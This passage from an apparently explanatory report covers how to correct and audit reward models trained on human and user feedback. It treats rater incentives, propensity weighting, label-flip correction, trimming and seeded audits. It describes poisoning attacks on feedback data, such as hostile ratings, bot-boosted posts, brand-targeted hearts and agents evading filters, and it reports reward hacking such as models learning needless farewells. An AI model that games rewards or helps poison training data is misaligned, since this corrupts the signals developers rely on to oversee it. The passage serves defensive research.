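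This rule can reward raters for being vague when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose raters grade replies as poor, fair or good. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more or less often each combination of grades occurs than it would by chance.

| | Colleague says poor | Colleague says fair | Colleague says good |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater says poor** | +5 | +1 | −6 |
| **Rater says fair** | +1 | +3 | −4 |
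| **Rater says good** | −6 | −4 | +10 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule counts only exact matches, so honest raters average 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.10, or 0.18. If both raters agreed to say "poor" whenever they thought "poor" or "fair", their average would rise to 0.20, because the two +1 entries would also count as matches.

Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement rule removes this advantage by treating any combination with a positive entry as a match. "Poor" and "fair" then count as agreeing, and honest raters score 0.20. Merging the two grades also scores 0.20, so it now only ties with honesty. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to score strictly higher: no two answers can have the same pattern of positive and negative entries, as "poor" and "fair" do in this table. Shnayder and colleagues also found that the grades students gave one another on a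 large online-course platform did not meet the condition that the exact-match rule needs, so the problem with that rule occurs in practice.

#### What these rules assume

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule assumes that the items are similar, that raters judge them independently, and that raters care only about their pay. Correlated agreement makes the same assumptions, and also requires the employer to know which answers tend to occur together, or to estimate this from many reports.

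Shnayder and colleagues also assume that raters value each extra point equally. If an employer pays a single bonus for reaching a certain score, a rater may prefer the strategy most likely to reach it, even if that strategy earns a lower score on average. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) looks for rules under which an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score.

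Collusion breaks the assumption that raters judge independently. Suppose the software shuffles the sides of each preference pair, and honest raters agree with each other on 68% of pairs. Their answers to unrelated pairs match half the time, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts the second rate from the first, gives them an average score of 0.18. If they all decide to pick the longer answer, they agree on every shared pair and score 0.50. The rule deters raters from always giving the same answer, but not from sharing a shortcut that gives different answers for different pairs.

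Raters who use the same chatbot get this advantage without conspiring. In the earlier example, where 30% of raters submit one chatbot's choices, the chatbot users agree with a random colleague 65% of the time and the careful raters 63%. After the deduction for chance, the chatbot users score about 0.15 and the careful raters about 0.13. The chatbot users earn more for less effort, and their advantage grows as more raters use the chatbot.

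It is less clear how often raters coordinate without being told to. Shnayder and colleagues cite one experiment in which people settled on uninformative answers, and another in which this did not seem to be a problem, possibly because there were too many possible answers to coordinate on. They also cite a proposal to check a random fraction of reports against the truth when raters might share an unintended source of answers. This helps, but it again requires known answers, and a chatbot that judges well will pass the checks.

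Recent work on language models mainly uses peer prediction to evaluate the models themselves. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026), a model's answer scores well if it helps a second model predict a third model's answer. The paper reports that the method resists deception. But models trained on similar text may share mistakes, as raters who use the same chatbot do. For human preference data, Liu, Cai and colleagues rely on gold questions, partly because raters' tastes differ, which makes it hard to tell from disagreement alone whether a rater is committed to the work.

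### How labelling firms track and pay for time

Scale AI has been accused of closely monitoring remote raters on its platform Outlier, where more than 900,000 freelancers produce training data for clients such as Meta, OpenAI and Google. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against the company in four European countries. According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, the complaints allege that up to 19 trackers follow people as they work and record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. A research collective found that the resulting file could be turned into a video replaying a whole session. The complaints also object to repeated identity checks using documents and video of the worker's face.

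Scale AI rejected the allegations the next day, saying it discloses its practices and that contributors agree to them, according to *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026). Regulators have not established any wrongdoing.

Firms have some reason to check who is working. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training work. One advertisement included a picture of an Outlier dashboard. If someone passes the entry test and then sells the account, the test hasn't assessed the person who does the rating.

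Detailed monitoring also creates records that others can steal. Mercor, another company that recruits people to train AI, faced at least seven class-action lawsuits after a data breach. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports claims that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers, and that Mercor monitored those computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

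Much of raters' working time may be unpaid. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, Outlier workers in Portugal, the US, the UK, Argentina and Germany said they were mostly not paid for training and meetings. Counting all unpaid time, one worker in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour, and one in the US estimated less than $5. These are individual estimates, but Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers, also covers unpaid training and time spent waiting for work.

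Unpaid training can lower data quality as well as workers' income. Suppose a project pays $15 an hour for ten hours of tasks but requires five unpaid hours studying its guidelines. A worker who spends the full five hours earns $10 an hour overall, while one who skims the guidelines in an hour earns about $13.60. The contract therefore encourages careless preparation, even if it rewards careful rating.

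Many of the legal disputes concern whether raters are independent contractors. US employees generally have a right to a minimum wage for the hours they work, including required training, while contractors do not. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that three class actions in seven months challenged Mercor's use of contractors. It also reports accusations that the company dismissed contractors and then offered them other work at a much lower rate. *AI Training Platform Misclassifies College Workers, Suit Says* (Morse, 2026) describes a proposed class action in California on behalf of thousands of college students and others. The suit alleges that a company called them contractors while controlling their assignments, pay and methods. A firm that closely tracks and times its raters may find it harder to argue that they run their own businesses.

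### Paying the public for votes

Yupp, which launched in June 2025, paid ordinary users to compare AI models. Users typed a prompt, saw two answers side by side, chose one and gave reasons. They then received a scratch card worth up to about 250 credits, with 1,000 credits equal to $1. Each prompt cost credits, and users could withdraw no more than $10 a day or $50 a month. The company sold the preference data to AI developers.

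In Tom's Guide's review *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, the rewards did not clearly depend on careful judgement. The reviewer found the amounts so random that equally useful feedback might earn very different sums, but noticed earning more after ticking more feedback options. If that pattern was real, it gave users a reason to tick boxes that did not apply. The reviewer made $6 in about 30 minutes but estimated typical earnings at $1–5 an hour.

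The monthly cap limited what a dishonest user could earn from one account, but someone with 100 accounts could have withdrawn up to $5,000 a month. To prevent this, Yupp would have needed a reliable way to stop people from opening many accounts, such as proof of personhood. Yupp also lacked the safeguard that people who ask a chatbot a question usually want the answer. Someone who asks only to earn credits has little reason to care which answer is better.

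Yupp raised $33 million and signed up more than 1.3 million users, but it closed less than a year after launching. Its founder, Pankaj Gupta, said the product had not gained enough traction, even though several AI developers were paying customers. He said he would return the remaining money to investors. In a report republished by Infinity Compliance, he mainly blamed the shift from single models to agents that use tools and outside services. The newsletter Failory also says the market had moved on by early 2026. Neither Gupta nor Failory blames the quality of the votes, so the closure is not evidence that paid voting produces bad data.

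### When honest work goes unpaid

Employers have good reason to refuse to pay for some work. Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier and complained that people cheat, then protest when they lose their accounts and pay. But a strict filter for cheating will also flag some honest raters.

ySense, a survey site that doesn't label AI data, warns in *In what cases will I NOT receive compensation for doing surveys* that it may withhold payment and close the account of anyone who finishes a survey in well under the average time. This catches people who click through without reading, but it may also catch fast readers and people who already know the subject. If tasks also have a maximum time, an honest rater can lose pay for working too slowly as well as too quickly.

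A careful rater has about a 1.2% chance of failing the earlier test with ten gold questions. If the rater takes such a test every week, the chance of failing at least once in 50 weeks is about 44%. An employer that closes accounts after a single failure would lose many of its careful raters within a year.

Raters also need to know why they failed to be able to challenge a mistake. The documents that Cox obtained require the reasons to be withheld when reviewers suspect AI use. This protects the test but leaves a wrongly accused contractor with no specific claim to answer. A reviewer who was not involved in the first decision could re-examine the evidence without revealing the test to the contractor.

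An employer can also decide separately whether to use a judgement and whether to pay for it. Dropping a suspicious judgement from the training set does little harm, whereas refusing to pay for it may cost an honest person an afternoon's wages. In the gold-question contract, raters have a reason to read at any level of base pay, because passing increases their bonus. The employer can therefore pay a guaranteed wage for all working time, including training, and add the bonus to it. A careless rater would keep the base wage until the employer had enough evidence to end the contract, but an honest rater who failed a test by bad luck would lose only the bonus.

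## Correcting the reward model for missing and false feedback

Good contracts reduce careless rating but don't eliminate it, and a developer has no contract with the users who tap hearts or copy answers. The developer can still correct for some errors during training if it knows how they arise. It needs to know how often satisfied users give feedback to correct for missing feedback, and how often labels are wrong, or at least how many labels one person could have supplied, to correct for false feedback.

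### Dividing by the propensity

Take a chatbot whose users like 50% of its factual answers and 80% of its chat replies. They copy 40% of the factual answers they like, but only 5% of the chat replies they like. The log therefore shows copies of 20% of factual answers and 4% of chat replies, and the less popular kind looks five times as good. If the developer knows the two propensities, it can divide by them and restore the true order:

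$$\frac{0.20}{0.40} = 0.50 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.04}{0.05} = 0.80$$

In training, the developer applies the same idea to single replies. If $Y$ is 1 for a copied reply and 0 otherwise, $t$ is the propensity, and $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that the user liked the reply, the corrected loss is

$$L = -\left[\, \frac{Y}{t} \log p + \left(1 - \frac{Y}{t}\right) \log (1 - p) \,\right]$$

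On average, users copy one in 20 of the chat replies they like, so a copied reply now counts as 20 liked replies. The other 19 were labeled "disliked" because users did not copy them. To cancel those labels on average, the copied reply also gets a weight of −19 on the second term.

Search engines had this problem long before chatbots. People click on the first result more often than the fifth partly because many never look as far as the fifth, an effect called position bias. Click models, which are statistical models of how people use search results, often treat the probability of a click as the product of two others: the probability that a user notices the result, and the probability that a user who notices it finds it worth opening. If 90% of people notice the first result and 40% of those want to open it, it gets clicks from 36%. If 30% notice the fifth and 60% of those want to open it,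 the fifth gets clicks from 18%, although it is the better result. *RLNVR* (Krishnan and Evans, 2025) cites 2005 work on search clicks by Joachims and colleagues as having established both the uses and the pitfalls of such signals.

A search engine can measure position bias by showing the same result first to some randomly chosen users and fifth to others, so any difference in clicks must come from the position. A chatbot developer can't do this for kinds of reply, because it can't present one reply as a factual answer to some people and as friendly chat to others. It could instead ask a random sample of users whether they liked a reply, then check what share of the satisfied ones copied it. That share is the propensity for that kind of reply. To compare two broad kinds of reply, the developer doesn't need the correction, since the survey measures liking directly. The propensities become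 useful afterwards, when the developer wants to score new replies of the same kinds from the logs alone.

### Estimating propensity from the logs

Wang and colleagues try to estimate liking and propensity together, without a survey. Their method, ImplicitRM, sorts replies into four groups, according to whether the user liked the reply and whether the user was disposed to act. A copied reply must belong to the group with both. An uncopied reply could belong to any of the other three, and the method calculates the chance of each from its current estimates. If it currently estimates that users like 80% of chat replies and act on 5% of those, the chance that a user liked a particular uncopied chat reply is

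$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.95}{1 - 0.8 \times 0.05} \approx 0.79$$

For an uncopied factual answer, the same calculation gives a 0.375 chance that the user liked it. The reward model then trains on these chances as partial labels, so an uncopied chat reply counts as 79% liked. A second model learns the propensities in the same way, and the cycle repeats with the new estimates.

Wang and colleagues tested this on three public datasets with ratings. They hid the ratings, simulated which liked replies would leave a sign, and trained reward models on the signs alone. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in the hidden ratings that each reward model explained.

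| Treatment of missing feedback | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Plain propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best of the other methods tried | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Plain propensity weighting did worse than no correction on HelpSteer and hardly better on UltraFeedback. Wang and colleagues explain that this version, designed for explicit ratings, treated every reply without feedback as disliked. ImplicitRM helped most when feedback was scarce. On UltraFeedback, its advantage over no correction was about 0.65 when 10% of liked replies received feedback, and about 0.10 when 90% did. The researchers also used the safety reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter model. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model scored 0.93 with ImplicitRM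 and 0.84 with no correction, where 1 means that every response was safe.

However, a copy log alone can't show which replies people liked, because it records only the product of liking and propensity. A 4% copy rate could come from 80% liking and a 5% propensity, or from 5% liking and an 80% propensity. ImplicitRM's formulas treat the two quantities symmetrically, and the proof that it is unbiased assumes that its estimates of the four groups are already correct. Separating the two quantities requires information from outside the log, such as what the underlying language model has already learned about good replies. The main experiments used a model that other developers had already trained as a reward model, although the gains also appeared with general-purpose Qwen3 and Llama 2 models.

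The simulation also left out the problem that motivates the method, which is that some kinds of liked reply are more likely to get feedback than others. According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose at random which liked replies would get feedback, so a liked factual answer and a liked chat reply had the same chance. The results therefore show only that the method can cope with feedback missing at random. Accuracy fell when the researchers froze the propensity estimates, but this doesn't show that the method can handle uneven feedback, because frozen estimates could be wrong even if the true propensity were the same for every reply.

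### Why small propensities are dangerous

Dividing by a small number magnifies random variation. Among 100 factual answers, the developer in the first example can expect 20 copies, give or take 4, so it will estimate that users like 50% of the answers, give or take 10 percentage points. Among 100 chat replies, it can expect 4 copies, give or take 2, so its estimate will be 80%, give or take 39 points. It would need about 1,500 chat replies to get an estimate as precise as the one from 100 factual answers.

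The weighting also magnifies mistakes in the propensity. If the developer sets the propensity for chat replies at 10% instead of 5%, it will estimate that users like 40% of them, and factual answers will again look better. Developers can keep their estimates stable by limiting how much one observation may count, but this brings back some of the bias. With a limit of 10, each copied chat reply would count as 10 liked replies instead of 20, so the estimate would again be 40%.

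Dividing by the propensity also inflates false feedback. If bots copied another 1% of each kind of reply, the estimate for factual answers would rise from 50% to 52.5%, and the estimate for chat replies from 80% to 100%. Wang and colleagues assume that every copy reflects real liking and leave misclicks to future work. A developer should therefore remove as many false copies as it can before making the correction.

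### Correcting for a known rate of wrong labels

In the earlier example, random clicking by 30% of raters reduced an 80% preference to a recorded 71%. A developer who knows the share of random clickers can undo this. A random clicker makes the same choice that an attentive rater would have made half the time, so 30% random clickers have the same effect as flipping 15% of the labels. With a flip rate $\varepsilon$ and a true share $p$, the recorded share is

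$$p_{\text{rec}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p_{\text{rec}} - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Here that gives $(0.71 - 0.15)/0.70 = 0.80$.

Random flips can't reverse the order of two answers if the flip rate is below 50%. The correction therefore matters mainly for the size of the preference, which a developer needs to weigh one reward against another. For the dangerous answer that 99% of attentive raters reject, the correction raises the Bradley-Terry gap from 1.68 back to 4.60.

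Most training sets contain only one judgement per pair, so there is no share of judgements to correct. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) corrects the loss instead. The paper deals mainly with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, but the same correction applies to reward models.

Let $L_A$ be the ordinary loss for a pair labelled as a win for A, and $L_B$ the loss if the label says B. The aim is to find corrected losses $\hat L_A$ and $\hat L_B$ that average out to the loss the developer would have had with clean labels:

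$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L_A + \varepsilon\,\hat L_B = L_A \qquad\qquad (1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L_B + \varepsilon\,\hat L_A = L_B$$

The first equation describes pairs on which the rater really preferred A, where the label says A with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and B with probability $\varepsilon$. Multiplying the first equation by $1-\varepsilon$ and the second by $\varepsilon$, then subtracting, gives

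$$\hat L_A = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L_A - \varepsilon\,L_B}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With a 15% flip rate, the corrected loss is $1.21\,L_A - 0.21\,L_B$. When a label is wrong, this loss pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than the ordinary loss would, but the correction works on average because most labels are right. The corrected loss also keeps pushing after the model fits a label, when the ordinary loss has almost no further effect. A large model trained on the same pairs for long enough might therefore become extremely confident about individual labels, including wrong ones.

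Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the correction on a task where they knew the true preferences, which they took from a sentiment classifier's scores. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small, old language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with 40% of the training labels flipped at random. The table gives the average score of the resulting reviews, out of a maximum of 1.

| Training data and loss | DPO | Reward model, then policy |
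|---|---|---|
| Clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 40% flipped, ordinary loss | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 40% flipped, label smoothing | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 40% flipped, corrected loss | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing, a common precaution against noisy labels, adds a little of the loss for the opposite label instead of subtracting it. This makes the model more cautious but moves its predicted preference further from the true one. A model trained on the recorded 71% with 15% smoothing would learn a preference of about 65%, when the true figure is 80%.

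The correction can't recover the information lost when labels are flipped. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound implies that, at a flip rate of $\varepsilon$, a developer needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as with clean labels, which is about twice as many at a 15% flip rate and 25 times as many at 40%.

### When the flip rate is wrong or varies

Employers can estimate the flip rate for paid raters from gold questions. If attentive raters pass 95% of them, random clickers pass 50%, and the average pass rate is 81.5%, then 30% of the raters are clicking at random. A developer who trains on users' thumbs-ups usually has no such test.

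Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also did not know the flip rate in a real set of preference data from Anthropic. They tried rates from 10% to 40% and kept 10%, which gave the best accuracy on test pairs. With Llama-2-7B as the policy, the corrected loss improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred answers by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. But the test pairs came from the same dataset, so if raters consistently preferred longer answers, for example, the test pairs would share that bias and could not reveal it.

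Correcting with the wrong flip rate can do as much harm as not correcting at all. If the true flip rate in the 80% example is 15% but the developer assumes 5%, it will estimate the preference at 73%. Assuming 25% gives 92%, and assuming 30% gives an impossible 102%. Estimates of strong preferences are even more sensitive to small errors. If the developer records 82.3% instead of 84.3% for the dangerous answer because of sampling error, the corrected gap drops from 4.60 to about 3.2.

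The flip rate may also vary from pair to pair. If raters read short answers carefully but skim long ones, the rate might be 5% for short pairs and 25% for long ones. Suppose attentive raters would prefer one answer 80% of the time in both cases. The recorded shares will then be 77% and 65%. A developer who corrects both using the average flip rate of 15% will estimate 89% and 71%, and will wrongly conclude that preferences between short answers are stronger.

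Targeted errors are harder to correct because they favour one side. In the earlier example, where 30% of raters submitted the same chatbot's choice, A's true share was 80%, but its recorded share was 56% if the chatbot picked B and 86% if it picked A. Correcting for a 15% flip rate gives 59% and 101%. To do better, the developer would have to know which answer the chatbot picked on each pair.

### Limiting the influence of hostile accounts

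Hostile users choose their errors, so the developer can't describe those errors with an average rate. The developer can still limit each user's influence.

The simplest limit is the cap on ratings per account described earlier. With a cap of five, an attacker would need 20 accounts to submit the 100 hostile ratings in Hillel and colleagues' experiment with false financial news. The cap would not stop an attacker who can buy accounts in bulk.

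Trust weights give more influence to accounts with a good record. A user's whole record is much stronger evidence of reliability than a single rating. If 5% of users are trolls who contradict the consensus 80% of the time, and everyone else contradicts it 20% of the time, a user whose only rating contradicts it has a 17% chance of being a troll, while one who contradicts it on eight items out of ten has a chance of over 99%. But people with unusual tastes will also lose influence, and new users will have very little. An attacker can earn trust before using it. An account that gives the obvious answer on 95 ordinary items and lies on five will seem more reliable than most honest raters.

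Trimming leaves out the entries that fit worst with the rest. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) covers the case where an attacker inspects the whole dataset and may alter a fixed share of the pairs in any way, changing the outputs as well as the judgements. The developer's algorithm fits a reward model, sets aside the pairs that are least likely under the model, and refits the model to the remainder. It repeats this until the fit stops improving noticeably, each time setting aside the same share of pairs as the attacker may alter.

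Suppose 90 honest voters choose between A and B, and 80% prefer A, giving 72 votes for A and 18 for B. If an attacker adds ten votes for B, A's share falls to 72%. Trimming 10% of the votes removes ten votes for B, since those are less likely, and returns A's share to 80%. But trimming would also remove ten votes for B if all 100 votes were honest, raising A's share from 80% to 89%. If the attacker had voted for A, trimming would raise A's share from 82% to 91%, further from the true 80%.

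After trimming the data, Mandal and colleagues keep a range of reward models that fit it about equally well, then choose the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. They prove limits on how far this policy can fall short of the best one, which depend on how thoroughly the data covers what a policy might do. With very thorough coverage, cutting the share of altered pairs to a hundredth lowers the limit by a factor of nearly 100. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, the limit falls by a factor of only about 10 or 3.

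The proofs assume that rewards depend linearly on known features of the output, and that the developer knows an upper limit on the share of altered pairs. Coverage is poorest for obscure subjects, such as the imaginary animal in Hillel and colleagues' study. If only attackers rate replies about it, a reward model can fit their ratings perfectly, so trimming may not remove them. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the same problem for systems with several agents.

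### The cost of making honesty the best strategy

People who aren't hostile may also misreport their preferences to get a model that suits them. Suppose five users want replies of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 500 words. If the developer asks each of them and uses the average, honest answers will produce replies of 240 words, but the fifth user can raise that to 500 by asking for 1,800. If the developer uses the median instead, replies will be 200 words long however much the fifth user exaggerates.

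A method for combining people's preferences is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their own, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that two recent methods are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic rater can make the trained policy almost worthless to the group by claiming a strong preference about a feature of the output that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

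They also show that, with $k$ raters and no further assumptions, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, deliver at most $1/k$ of the average benefit that the best policy would provide. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. According to this theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options.

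For example, suppose the rule always picks the policy that the first of ten raters values most. That rater values policy A at 0.99 and policy B at 1, while the other nine value A at 1 and B at 0. The rule picks B, which has an average value of 0.1, although A has an average value of 0.999. Getting more judgements from each rater would not help, because the rule picks B even when every rater's values are known exactly.

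Kleine Buening and colleagues get a better result by assuming that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently. They fit a separate reward model to each rater and take the median weight raters give each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. This method is approximately strategyproof under that assumption, which is unlikely to hold exactly for a chatbot, since it is hard to make replies more thorough without making them longer.

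The method also needs a lot of data from each person. One part of the possible shortfall shrinks as the number of raters grows, but another part grows in proportion to that number. To keep the second part constant with ten times as many raters, the developer needs 100 times as many judgements from each rater. Paid raters on long contracts might provide that many, but most users leave far too few reactions.

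Medians can also hide serious harm to a minority. If three users rate a reply 8 and two rate it 0, the median is 8. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, harmful advice went to only 2% of users, so a median over all users would not have reflected it.

### Does subtracting a user's baseline resist manipulation?

Krishnan and Evans propose a simpler safeguard. Their system, Walter, trains a language model with 0.5 billion parameters to write posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. The model learns from reactions to real people's posts, with a repost worth 9 points, a reply 4 and a like 1. Because popular accounts get more reactions whatever they write, Walter subtracts from each post's score the account's average score on its last five posts that contained a link. They write that this also makes it harder for fake or coordinated campaigns to distort the reward.

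They did not test this claim, and they list resistance to gaming as future work. They describe their results, which come from six prompts, as preliminary and not statistically validated. They also did not measure how Bluesky users reacted to the posts the trained model wrote.

The claim is partly plausible. If bots add 100 reposts to everything an account publishes, each post gains 900 points, but after five posts the baseline has also risen by 900 and the advantage disappears. If they boost only one post, it keeps all 900 points because the baseline has not yet changed. An attacker could also start a new account for each campaign, since an account without a history has a baseline of zero.

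Subtracting a baseline also creates a new way to attack other users. Bots could boost a rival's post by 900 points, which would raise the rival's baseline by 180 for the next five posts and make each of them score 180 points too low.

Walter's next step increases the influence of boosted posts. It compares each newly written post with all the old ones, multiplies each similarity by the old post's success on a scale from 0 to 1, and uses the highest result as the reward. If honest posts score between 0 and 100 and a boosted one scores 1,000, the best honest post drops to 0.1 on that scale. The model will then earn most of its reward by imitating the boosted post. A median, unlike a maximum, is barely affected by one extreme entry.

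A chatbot developer could apply the same idea to users by subtracting each user's usual rate of hearts from each of their reactions. A bot that taps a heart on every reply would then have no effect, because each heart would count as $1 - 1 = 0$. But a bot that taps hearts only on replies about a certain brand, and ignores an equal number of other replies, would still add 0.5 for each reply about the brand and subtract 0.5 for each of the others. Baselines are therefore a reasonable way to adjust for users who give hearts often or rarely, but they offer little protection against targeted manipulation.

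### Matching remedies to errors

Each correction needs some information that the feedback itself doesn't supply.

| Error | Remedy | What the developer needs | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users like replies but leave no sign | Divide by propensity | The propensity for each kind of reply | Propensities are tiny, or some signs are false |
| Raters click at random | Correct for the flip rate | The flip rate | The rate varies, or errors favour one side |
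| One account sends many ratings | Cap ratings per account | A way to limit accounts per person | The attacker has many accounts |
| Some users are persistently hostile | Weight accounts by trust | A long record for each account | The attacker behaves well on ordinary items |
| An attacker alters a small share of entries | Trim the worst-fitting entries | An upper limit on that share | No honest entries contradict the false ones |
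| Users exaggerate to get their way | Take medians across users | Many judgements from each user | Features depend on one another, or a minority suffers |
| Some users react more than others | Subtract each user's baseline | A history for each user | The manipulation is selective |

None of these corrections can recover preferences that never show up in the feedback. If users never copy a certain kind of reply, its copy rate and its propensity are both zero, and dividing one by the other is undefined. The developer has to ask users directly what they think of those replies.

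These methods also can't correct a mistake that most raters share, because each relies on the majority, a known error rate or some trusted record to identify the right answer. If most raters consult the same chatbot, trimming and trust weights will remove the careful raters who disagree with it.

The corrections also don't remove sincere approval of bad advice. All the formulas above would leave the ratings from Cheng and colleagues' live chats unchanged if the propensity were 100%, the flip rate were zero and there were no attackers. The corrections can improve a developer's estimate of what users approved of, but the developer needs evidence from outside the ratings to learn whether the advice helped.

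## Auditing a signal in use

An audit gathers that outside evidence. It also checks the corrections, because a propensity or error rate that was right last year may be wrong now. Developers should decide what counts as failure before they see the results, since a team that has just watched thumbs-ups rise will be inclined to excuse a bad result elsewhere. AI feedback seems to have no agreed thresholds, so most of those below are only examples.

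### Before training

The developer first draws a random sample of positive labels, traces each one to the account that left it, and has a reviewer read that account's history. The sample should consist of labels, not accounts. If 900 users leave one heart each and one bot leaves 100, the bot is one account in 901 but supplies 10% of the hearts.

Suppose reviewers judge 25 of 500 sampled hearts to be false. That is 5%, give or take about two percentage points. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they catch 60% of false labels and wrongly condemn 1% of genuine ones, the contaminated share is

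$$\frac{0.05 - 0.01}{0.60 - 0.01} \approx 0.068$$

An audit could borrow its threshold for failure from advertising. The Media Rating Council's *Invalid Traffic Detection and Filtration Standards Addendum* (2020), an industry standard for measuring audiences, generally treats errors as material once they reach 5% of reported activity. A developer should apply such a limit to each subject as well as to the whole dataset. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment with financial news, the 100 hostile ratings made up only 1% of the data but probably almost all of the ratings on their subject.

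The next step is to find out what the reward model responds to before training a policy against it. Han and colleagues made sure that their heart model's scores correlated only weakly with reply length, and length then changed by no more than 2% in training. The needless farewells still appeared, because checking for length could not detect a preference for goodbyes. A developer can test for many such preferences by changing one feature of a reply and scoring it again.

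| Change to the reply | Where to try it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same points in more words | Any reply | The score usually rises |
| Add exclamation marks and kind phrases | Factual answers | A cheerful wrong answer beats a plain correct one |
| Add a farewell | The start of a conversation | The score usually rises |
| Comply instead of refusing | Harmful requests | The score usually rises |
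| Side with the user | Quarrels where the user is clearly at fault | The score usually rises |

Some scores will rise by chance, so "usually" needs a number, such as 60% of 1,000 replies.

Finding a bias does not always make it easy to remove. Han and colleagues saw that their model penalised correct refusals, but filtering unsafe examples out of its training data helped only marginally. They relied on the separate safety reward instead, and safety scores still fell in both versions they trained on hearts.

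### Seeded tests

The developer also needs to know how much false feedback its filters and reviewers catch. It can measure this with a seeded test, in which it adds false feedback of its own making to a copy of the feedback pipeline and counts how much gets through. The people running the filters should not know which entries are seeds, and no seed should reach the live reward model. In advertising, the Media Rating Council similarly lets companies acquire suspect traffic for testing if they promptly remove all of it from billable counts and reported metrics.

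The seeds should imitate several kinds of attack, and the catch rate should be reported separately for each. Suppose the filters catch 98 of 100 hearts from one hyperactive account, 70 of 100 from accounts that left a single heart each, and 10 of 100 from AI agents that browse at human speed. The average catch rate is 59%, but an attacker who learns that the filters miss most hearts from agents will use agents. Even if the filters catch all 100 seeds of one kind, they could still be missing about 3% of such entries. The test also covers only attacks that somebody thought of.

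Even if the filters catch most of the seeds, the rest may be enough to corrupt the reward model. To check, the developer can train two copies of the model, one with the surviving seeds and one without. If the first copy scores the promoted content noticeably higher, the filters have failed, regardless of the share of seeds they caught.

A dispute in advertising shows why the test must follow each seed to the end. AdExchanger reports that in March 2025 the advertising-technology firm Adalytics examined ads served to three kinds of harmless bots. One of them, HTTP Archive, crawls the web to study how pages are built and usually identifies itself as a bot. Adalytics found that platforms that publicly claimed to filter bots had served ads to bots that identified themselves. DoubleVerify, one of the criticised vendors, called the findings inaccurate and misleading in its *Response to Adalytics’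 March 28 GIVT Report*.

The Media Rating Council's *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explains that accredited vendors must remove bot traffic from their counts after an ad has appeared, while other companies decide whether to serve the ad. An ad that reached a bot therefore does not prove that the vendor's final count included it. Both sides had a commercial or institutional interest in the outcome, and the public could not check the final counts. Similarly, a bot's tap on a chatbot's heart button does not prove that the bot corrupted the reward. The developer has to check whether that tap reached the training data.

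### During training

Once training begins, the developer needs a measure other than the score that training raises. The developer can repeat the Anthropic experiment that Lambert reproduces: fit a separate reward model to each half of the accounts, train the AI against one, and watch for the point where gains on that model no longer carry over to the other. This comparison can't reveal a habit common to both halves, such as tapping a heart in response to a goodbye. To detect a shared habit, the developer needs to fit the second reward model to a different kind of data, such as expert annotators' comparisons.

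Nie and colleagues calculate win rates with two reward models. One scores each reply alone and guides training, while the other compares both replies and is used only for evaluation. Because both were trained on the same preference data, they may share its biases. Testing the reward model on a different set of prompts gave a clearer warning about V12, the release that people used less.

A workable rule is to stop and return to an earlier version of the model if the two scores move in opposite directions at three checks in a row. The developer should also investigate any sudden change in style, even if both scores are rising.

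Nie and colleagues track features such as emojis or the phrase "I feel like". They compare how often each feature occurs in the replies annotators chose and in those they rejected, because training may amplify a feature that is more common in the chosen replies. They then measure the same features in the model's replies after each stage of training to find out which stage caused a change.

These checks are easy to run because they need no users. Han and colleagues found that the model said goodbye more often at the smaller weight on hearts. In 5,000 test replies from each version, that increase would mean 100 replies containing "bye" instead of 36, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

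However, counting goodbyes only helps if somebody thinks to do it. A program can help by listing the words and phrases whose frequency has changed most since the last version, so that a person can read through them. Han and colleagues relied on a sentiment classifier and on reading examples, and they concede that this approach does not scale and misses subtler changes.

### After release

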